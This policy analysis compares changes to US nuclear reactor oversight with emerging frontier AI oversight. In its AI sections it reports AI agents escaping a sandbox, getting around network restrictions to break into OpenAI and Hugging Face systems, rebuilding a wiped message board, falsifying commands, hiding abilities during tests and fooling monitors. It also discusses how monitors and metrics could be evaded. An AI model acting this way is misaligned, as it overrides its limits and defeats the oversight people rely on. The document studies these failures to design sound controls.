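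Wright (2025), in *SECY-25-0045*, voted against the simplified version because he still found it too subjective, but did not want to lose the only part of the process that tracks safety culture. He asked the staff to look for objective measures. Nieh advised against this, saying the agency had little expertise in the subject. The commissioners told the staff to reconsider the thresholds or find another objective way to identify a theme.

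### The new more-than-minor test

The more-than-minor test decides whether a problem becomes a finding. Herrera recorded the commissioners' approval of a new version in March 2026, and it took effect on 18 May. A problem now generally counts only if it had an actual effect. For example, an unplanned scram counts, but a fault that might have caused one usually does not.

According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a problem with standby safety equipment is minor if the equipment was operable, meaning able to do its safety job, without any repair, temporary measure, changed procedure or new analysis. If the equipment needed one of these to be operable, the problem is a Green finding. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment operable is therefore usually minor.

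NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* describes two concessions to people who feared losing early warnings. Inspectors can document a problem that is new, keeps recurring or removes a large part of the safety margin, if headquarters agrees. Their reports can also list "noteworthy" entries from the licensee's corrective action program so that later inspectors can check the repairs.

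Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), inspectors may stop work on a problem before reaching the test if it is unclear whether the licensee broke a rule, the problem could not be worse than Green, and settling the question would take too much effort. Once an inspection ends, managers must decide every week whether each open question is still worth pursuing.

In August the NRC also relaxed some criteria for more serious radiation findings, although it had presented the May revision as a change only to the line between minor and Green. NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) lists two conditions that used to place a finding above Green: a "compromised ability to assess dose" and a "substantial potential for overexposure". Either one now shows only that the problem is more than minor.

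### Two problems under the old and new tests

Under the NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2019), part of the inspectors' guidance for the old test, a problem could count even if the equipment was still operable. Two of its examples show what has changed.

One case concerns a pump that supplies water to the reactor's cooling system. It vibrated at 0.324 inches per second, just below the acceptance limit of 0.325 but above the licensee's own warning level of 0.320. The licensee should then have started testing the pump every nine months instead of every 18, but nobody noticed the high reading. Later tests showed that the vibration had not worsened.

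The other concerns a cooling water tank that the licensee had modified to withstand an earthquake. The supporting calculation used the wrong pipe lengths. Suppose engineers then had to use a different calculation method to show that the tank would survive.

| Problem | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pump test | Finding, if more than nine months passed before anyone noticed | Minor, because the pump stayed operable without repair or new analysis |
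| Error in the tank calculation | Finding, because there was reasonable doubt that the tank would survive an earthquake | Green finding, because the licensee needed a new analysis to show that the tank was operable |

The pump was within about 0.3 percent of its limit, and the licensee had missed the extra test meant to catch further wear. Under the new test for findings, this would count only if headquarters agreed to an exception. The tank example shows that a problem can still count without any equipment failing. But if engineers repeated the original calculation with the right lengths and the tank passed, an inspector might call that a new analysis and the licensee might disagree.

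### Consistency and early warning

The old test relied on phrases such as "reasonably be viewed as a precursor", which the NRC never defined. It could also give a harmless arithmetic error the same Green rating as a broken pump, so readers of the reports could not easily tell them apart. Green findings should now mean more, and inspectors in different regions should agree more often about what to document. When they disagree, a review board considers the case and a headquarters official must approve the result. King also found that five other federal agencies concentrate formal enforcement on serious, wilful or repeated violations.

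These are good reasons for a clearer test, but not necessarily for a higher threshold. The NRC could have defined its terms so that the missed pump test still counted. Instead, it clarified the test and raised the threshold at the same time, partly so that staff would spend less time on problems of very low significance.

The staff recognised that a test based on actual effects could miss repeated failures if a licensee kept restoring equipment quickly without fixing the cause. They argued that other safeguards would reveal such patterns, and listed yearly engineering inspections first. The commissioners approved the test and, in the same decision, reduced those inspections to one every three years.

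The public will also learn less about small problems. An entry in the new list gives a document number and a short description, without the reasoning that inspectors provide for a finding. Counts of Green findings after May 2026 will not be comparable with earlier counts. The NRC could preserve the comparison by applying both tests to a sample of problems for a year and publishing the difference.

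### How the changes combine at one plant

The next table shows what would happen to an imaginary reactor under three versions of the Action Matrix. In this example, the licensee corrects nothing, so the plant never passes a supplemental inspection.

| Quarter | What happens | Column, 2000 rules | Column, 2016 rules | Column, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first | White finding: inspectors discover a badly fitted generator belt (mitigating systems) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
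| Year 1, second | White finding: the licensee discovers a neglected pump (mitigating systems) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 1, third | Scram indicator turns White (initiating events) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Year 2, third | Both faults remain uncorrected | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Under the 2000 rules, the two Whites in mitigating systems degrade that cornerstone, and by the end it has been degraded long enough to put the plant in Column 4. Under the 2016 rules, the plant reaches Column 3 only when it has three Whites in the reactor safety area. Under the 2026 rules, the pump finding does not count because the licensee identified it, and the other two Whites cannot together put the plant in Column 3.

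Because the plant stays in Column 2, it also avoids the NRC's own review of whether a weak safety culture contributed to its problems. The 2015 instruction to look for common causes might not help either, because only one of the two faults in mitigating systems is now an input.

Suppose inspectors also find six missed tests at this plant within a year, all because workers ignored the same kind of instruction. The equipment stayed operable each time. Before 2026, inspectors could have documented six Green findings with the same tag, enough for a cross-cutting theme. Under the new test, all six are minor unless headquarters agrees to an exception. Without one, there are no findings to tag, so lowering the threshold for a theme would not help.

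## Thresholds and graded responses in frontier AI oversight, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023 their developers have published frameworks that link what a model can do to the precautions it needs. California and the European Union have passed laws whose duties depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested that all developers limit capability using one shared measure.

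### OpenAI's capability thresholds

The idea behind the company frameworks came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

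In May 2026 the company added a second document to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for each of three kinds of risk, shown here in simplified form:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help similar to public resources, or helps with known methods | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
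| Biological and chemical weapons | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Loss of human control | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

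OpenAI has a fourth category, for harmful manipulation of people, but has not yet developed tiers for it.

OpenAI tests its own models and decides beforehand what scores would suggest that a model may have reached a tier. Low scores can help rule this out, but high scores do not prove it, so the company also considers other evidence, such as tests by outside experts. The final decision is what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". An internal safety advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

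OpenAI's most definite rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But the company decides what is acceptable, and it adapts the safeguards to each model instead of prescribing a fixed set for each tier. This is useful because a model available only to a few security firms needs different safeguards from one that anyone can use, but an outsider who knows a model's tier cannot tell exactly what OpenAI has to do.

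A model in the second tier for loss of control can, by definition, evade detection by several kinds of test, so it might also be able to hide that it had reached that tier. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a test result as the minimum a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

In August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold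 triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards, but not a ban on release.

### OpenAI's reviews and halt orders

A threshold that applies only at release does not address harm that a model causes during training. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because one of them had escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and gained limited access to the internet.

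During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

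OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current controls. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI continually tests the containment with its strongest models. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

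The automatic stop is much closer to a fixed response than the capability tiers are. Reaching the internet is a specific event, and nobody has to weigh the evidence before the job stops. But the stop works only if the monitoring detects the connection, and OpenAI runs both the monitoring and the reviews. These are company rules, so OpenAI can change them.

### Anthropic's pause commitments

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this decision when it organised a statement against the company in November.

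Anthropic can still choose to pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

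The 14-day wait is a set response, but no measurement triggers it. It applies equally to small and large improvements, which makes it easy to follow and hard to dispute. But two weeks may be too short to find a subtle problem in a model much more capable than the last one.

### Computing thresholds in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the news aggregator TensorFeed, it covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

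The law therefore makes parts of a voluntary promise binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. Vague thresholds are harder to violate than precise ones, so companies have a reason to keep theirs vague.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's governance framework is also the public summary of its safety plan under that code.

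Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Crossing the computing threshold brings a model under the rules, but the Commission must decide whether the developer has broken them before it imposes any penalty.

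The computing used to train a model is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computing, so the model may fall below a threshold it would once have crossed.

### US federal controls and the three bills

The federal government has so far relied mainly on requests. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. In June his administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The White House's SI (superintelligence) Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

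Three proposals in Congress would put federal oversight on a firmer legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Models undergo evaluation, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
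| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model must meet government safety standards before release or internal use |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

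The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies, somewhat as resident inspectors work at reactors, and would test models that the public may never see. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could require companies to set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used in development. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let the government ban fully automated AI research.

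The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, and these would take effect almost immediately. Most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The limits on growth would also need a measure of capability that companies and the government both accept.

### The perplexity proposal

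OpenAI's chief scientist suggested such a measure in November. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and that later techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. He wants developers to compare their progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

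A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a test text of N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a test text has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

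Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on a set of its own internal source code, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If the logarithm is natural, this corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

Pachocki proposed shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models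 do.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for crossing it. The proposal does not currently bind any company.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

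His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of what makes recent models capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Approximate loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
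| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred any model with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the measure by changing how it trains or tests a model. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. In the earlier example, the better model gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2. If its developer trained it to give one of them a probability of 1/32, the product of the four probabilities would fall to 1/256 and the perplexity would rise from 2 to 4, although the model might be just as useful.

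Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme case in which a model never produces the letter Z. The model has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They think skilled auditors would catch anything so crude by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also give the model extra training to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. A company that had changed its training method for good reasons and happened to raise its model's perplexity would be harder to judge.

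Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would shift development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Capabilities might then jump when the limit rose.

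Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. This problem seems easier to solve, because an outside body could test every company's models on the same text, which Larsen and colleagues consider fairly easy.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and he wanted to combine it with other measurements, so Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on perplexity alone. Kaplan prefers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to define.

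### How much a perplexity limit could slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much models improve without better pretraining. He used 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their scores on a capability index depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent.

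Ivanov was unsure whether his result would hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on other improvements. Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which counters the criticism that recent models look better in OpenAI's figures because they train on more code.

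The effect of a limit also depends on when it starts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A limit in those years would have done little, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit now would restrict OpenAI much more.

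Larsen and colleagues suspect that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could help its developer build smarter models without crossing the limit. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply, because a weak standard could be improved later. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted the discovery of better training methods, so that companies could not save up improvements for when the limit rises.

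## Which parts of reactor oversight could carry over to frontier AI

Researchers have looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI since at least 2015. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works. Many concern the early atomic age, arms races or international agencies, and the regulation of power plants is a newer subject. The review does not mention the Reactor Oversight Process, and there seems to be no published study of which parts of the process would work for AI. Conclusions below that cite no source are inferences from the reactor record.

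### What researchers have drawn from nuclear regulation

The works on domestic safety rules mostly recommend that developers decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and that one outside body have a clear mandate to oversee them. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, would require developers to show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) presents resident inspectors and explicit accident probabilities as the NRC's response to Three Mile Island, although the agency had begun trying both before the accident.

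Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn’t law* that expert agencies have succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, but that nobody can audit an AI system directly against a rule, because its behaviour emerges from training instead of from a design. They propose adapting the agency model. Hatz lists further differences, including the speed of AI progress, the dominance of private companies and the lack of agreement about the risks, but argues that a comparison can still be useful when it shows what would not work.

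The NRC is adapting its oversight methods to the construction of advanced reactors, using performance monitoring, risk-rated findings and an overall assessment. This suggests that these parts can work outside their original setting. But applying them to AI would be a much larger change, because here the same agency is still overseeing nuclear work under the same laws.

### Shared safety goals

The designers of the Reactor Oversight Process knew which accident they most wanted to prevent, and engineers could estimate how often it would happen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts the goal of fewer than one core melt in 10,000 years of reactor operation with the lack of similar thresholds for AI. AI developers worry about disasters as different as cyberattacks, new weapons and loss of human control, and nobody has a tested way to estimate how likely any of them is.

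The NRC chose its cornerstones by working back from harm to the public, which did not require such an estimate. An AI regulator could choose its own the same way.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine whether a developer's monitoring catches harmful actions by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), whether security controls contain the agents if monitoring fails, and whether the models keep to the aims their developers intended. These three areas resemble the layers of defence in depth and could be a starting point for AI cornerstones. They cover only AI that developers use internally, so a regulator would need further cornerstones for misuse by customers and theft of a model.

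### Indicators with thresholds

The NRC could base many of its first thresholds on the records of about a hundred broadly similar reactors. The plants also changed slowly, so a figure from the 1990s remained a reasonable standard for years. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong post, Michael Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. With five companies, a threshold that 95 percent of them would meet is the worst company's figure. Developers also change their models and tools constantly, so a result that was normal last year may not be a useful standard this year.

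However, a regulator can set thresholds without such records, as expert panels did for some reactor indicators. AI experts could do the same, as long as they revised the thresholds often.

Overseers of frontier AI would have plenty to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes at least 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. One comes from an experiment that tests whether the safeguards a developer has in use catch an AI system trying to sabotage the research. Like the NRC's indicator for emergency drills, this metric tests a safeguard before anyone needs it.

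### Risk-rated findings

The NRC rates a broken generator using a model that links the fault to core damage. AI has no equivalent model. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI have begun to study how failures could arise when AI agents write code inside AI companies. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, they borrowed three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. Such methods can show how one failure might lead to another, but assigning a colour based on risk would also require probabilities.

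Those probabilities are hard to combine when an agent might be working against its safeguards. Suppose monitors miss one harmful action in ten and a sandbox fails to hold an agent one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed one time in 1,000. If the agent disables the monitors first, it escapes unnoticed one time in 100. Reactor safeguards can also fail together, as when a hard frost disables two generators, but an agent might deliberately look for ways to cause such failures.

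An AI regulator would therefore have to rely on decision tables, as the NRC does for security and emergency planning. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. A table might rate such a flaw White if another safeguard still covered the agent, Yellow if none did, and Red if an agent had used the flaw to reach a critical system. These ratings would reflect experts' judgement of urgency rather than a calculated risk.

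### Set responses

The Action Matrix works over months. This is tolerable at a reactor because most faults change little while officials discuss them, and the agency can order a shutdown if one gets worse.

AI agents can act much faster. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

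This makes some automatic responses more valuable for AI than for reactors. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to trading halts on stock exchanges, which start at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to make the decision in a crisis. They also want developers to show that a stop has been used or tested under independent observation.

Several researchers nevertheless warn against setting detailed rules too early. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. They argue that detailed rules quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, also prefers to give officials discretion, so that they can start with informal advice and escalate to delaying a release if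 necessary.

Millstone is a strong argument against relying on discretion alone, because officials there kept finding reasons to wait. A regulator could require a minimum response, such as an outside investigation within a set number of days, and let officials decide whether to go further. To do less, they would have to publish their reasons, as the NRC does when it deviates from the matrix. Any such scheme needs legal force, which the US government's requests to developers lack.

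### Resident inspectors

The small number of AI companies makes it hard to set thresholds but easy to station inspectors. Bennett notes that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size at six AI companies would need 90 to 120 people. Recruiting them would be harder than funding the posts, because the companies can pay experts much more than a government can.

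Reactor oversight relies on a legal right of access that AI evaluators lack. NRC inspectors can enter a plant because its licence depends on allowing them in, whereas evaluators at AI companies have so far depended on agreements. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved or directly view the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish.

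The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. This is an advance, but a company can withdraw its promise when the findings become awkward. Wills would make access compulsory by banning companies from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind this proposal, argues that governments should give officials such wide discretion only where no other form of regulation would work, and that frontier AI meets this test.

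AI inspectors may not need to be based on site. Bennett expects AI to resemble finance, where supervisors can do almost everything remotely. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to work on site, where they can easily question staff and examine sensitive systems without sending data over the internet. They agree with Bennett that oversight should be continuous, because a company's systems may change soon after a short visit.

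To keep inspectors independent, Wills suggests moving them at least every five years, compared with the NRC's limit of seven. Rotation is more awkward in AI because there are only a few companies, they compete fiercely, and an inspector who moves between them knows their secrets. Wills also suggests sending a second team to compare all the companies on one subject. This would add a new perspective without moving the resident inspectors.

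### Public results

The NRC can publish comparable results because every plant uses the same definitions and the law requires accurate figures. AI companies have no common definitions and no general duty to report such figures. Even a very small gap in overall monitoring can include the most dangerous activity. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

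Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely embarrassed it, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The NRC similarly withholds security results and publishes the rest.

When reporting is voluntary, a company that reports may look worse than one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues still think one developer could start alone by publishing who can stop a project, how often people have challenged decisions, and how many decisions changed as a result. This information would not reveal how its models work. But the public could compare companies only if they all had the same duty to report.

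### A worked example: unauthorised actions by AI agents

An invented indicator shows what a regulator would have to settle. It adapts the formula for scrams:

value = (unauthorised actions in the last four quarters × 1,000,000) ÷ (agent-hours in the same four quarters)

An agent-hour is one hour in which one agent is running with access to tools. An agent takes an unauthorised action when it enters a system, uses a password or changes data without permission, whether or not this does harm. Permissions must be written down before the task begins, and several steps towards the same end count as one action.

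Real data are scarce. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four cases come to 28 per million records, or 57 per million agent-hours if the tests averaged half an hour and 14 if they averaged two hours. The cases occurred in tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence about ordinary work.

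Suppose experts set the White threshold at 2 unauthorised actions per million agent-hours, and a company runs 8 million agent-hours a year with a true rate of 1 per million. It would average eight unauthorised actions a year, and its indicator would turn White at 17. If the actions occur independently, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4 percent. If the true rate doubled, the chance of a White would be about 43 percent, compared with 14 percent for a reactor whose scrams doubled from one a year to two, because the company's indicator draws on more data.

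But the actions may not be independent. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, so one flaw may cause many incidents at once. The agents at OpenAI also communicated between tests that were meant to be separate. A regulator should therefore investigate any break-in at another organisation, whatever the rate.

A bigger problem is that the company can count only what its monitors catch:

reported rate = true rate × share of activity monitored × share of unauthorised actions caught

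Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitors caught 52 percent of bad behaviour on average without access to an agent's reasoning, and 80 percent with it. Suppose the true rate of bad behaviour is 4 per million and the company monitors 90 percent of activity. If its monitors can't see the agent's reasoning, it reports a rate of 1.9 per million (4 × 0.9 × 0.52), which is Green. If they can, it reports 2.9 per million (4 × 0.9 × 0.8), which is White, so the company gets a worse rating for improving its monitoring.

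It could also lower the figure in other ways:

| Method | Example | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the monitoring | The company stops monitoring agents' reasoning | Evaluators plant known unauthorised actions and count how many the monitors catch |
| Add easy work | With 20 actions in 8 million hours, the value is 2.5; another 4 million hours of trivial tasks lower it to 1.7 | Evaluators compare the hours with computing records and calculate a separate rate for risky work |
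| Widen permissions | Every agent may use the internet, so reaching it no longer counts | Evaluators check whether each task needs the access |
| Relabel incidents | The company records a break-in as a configuration error | Evaluators classify a sample of incidents themselves |

The most important check is to plant unauthorised actions and count how many the monitors catch. Evaluators could not estimate the rate of real ones by rereading random records, because at 4 per million agent-hours, a sample of 10,000 agent-hours would contain an average of only 0.04. If they planted 50 and the monitors caught 40, they could estimate a catch rate of 80 percent, with a confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent.

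The planted actions would have to resemble what a determined agent might do. In METR's pilot, simple tricks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors. Evaluators would also need records that the agents could not alter. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10 percent of agent activity was missing from the records. They also found that agents had used techniques for falsifying their commands in roughly 7 percent of those they reviewed.

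Evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new generation of models. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute study drawing on 25 expert interviews, examines how oversight could deteriorate as AI systems advance.

### Misleading test scores

Unauthorised actions can only be counted after they happen, so a regulator would also want to test models beforehand. Test scores can mislead if the questions leak into the training data, because a model may repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test, which raises the score more than the ability the test is meant to measure. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often reduces both problems.

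A model that behaves differently when it is being tested is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which models hid dangerous abilities during tests, and a training run in which a model mentioned more and more often that it was being evaluated. Some of this evidence comes from experiments designed to produce the behaviour, so it shows what models can do, not how often they do it. Still, reactor inspectors do not have this problem with equipment, because a standby pump works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, although its operators may behave differently.

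*Certified Safe* (2024), a plan based on aircraft certification for government approval of AI models, lists creating reliable experiments among its five major challenges. Until such tests exist, a good score on an AI evaluation is weaker evidence of safety than a successful pump test at a nuclear plant.

### Whether to start with imperfect indicators

The case for starting now is that nobody can learn what is normal without collecting figures. The NRC also began with rough thresholds and replaced several poor indicators after using them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that explicit thresholds give developers a reason to evaluate their models rigorously. Rosenbacke and colleagues studied 50 older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, and concluded that almost all began as a single rule. However, they studied only safeguards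 that lasted, so their work cannot show how many such rules never became lasting safeguards.

The argument against using performance indicators for AI is that poor ones could make people feel safe when they are not. This happened at Davis-Besse even though the NRC had inspectors on site and decades of experience with reactors. An AI regulator would know less than the NRC did about what it had failed to measure. Companies might also try to improve their indicators and neglect everything else, and officials might cite a run of good results as a reason to inspect less, as the NRC did in 2026.

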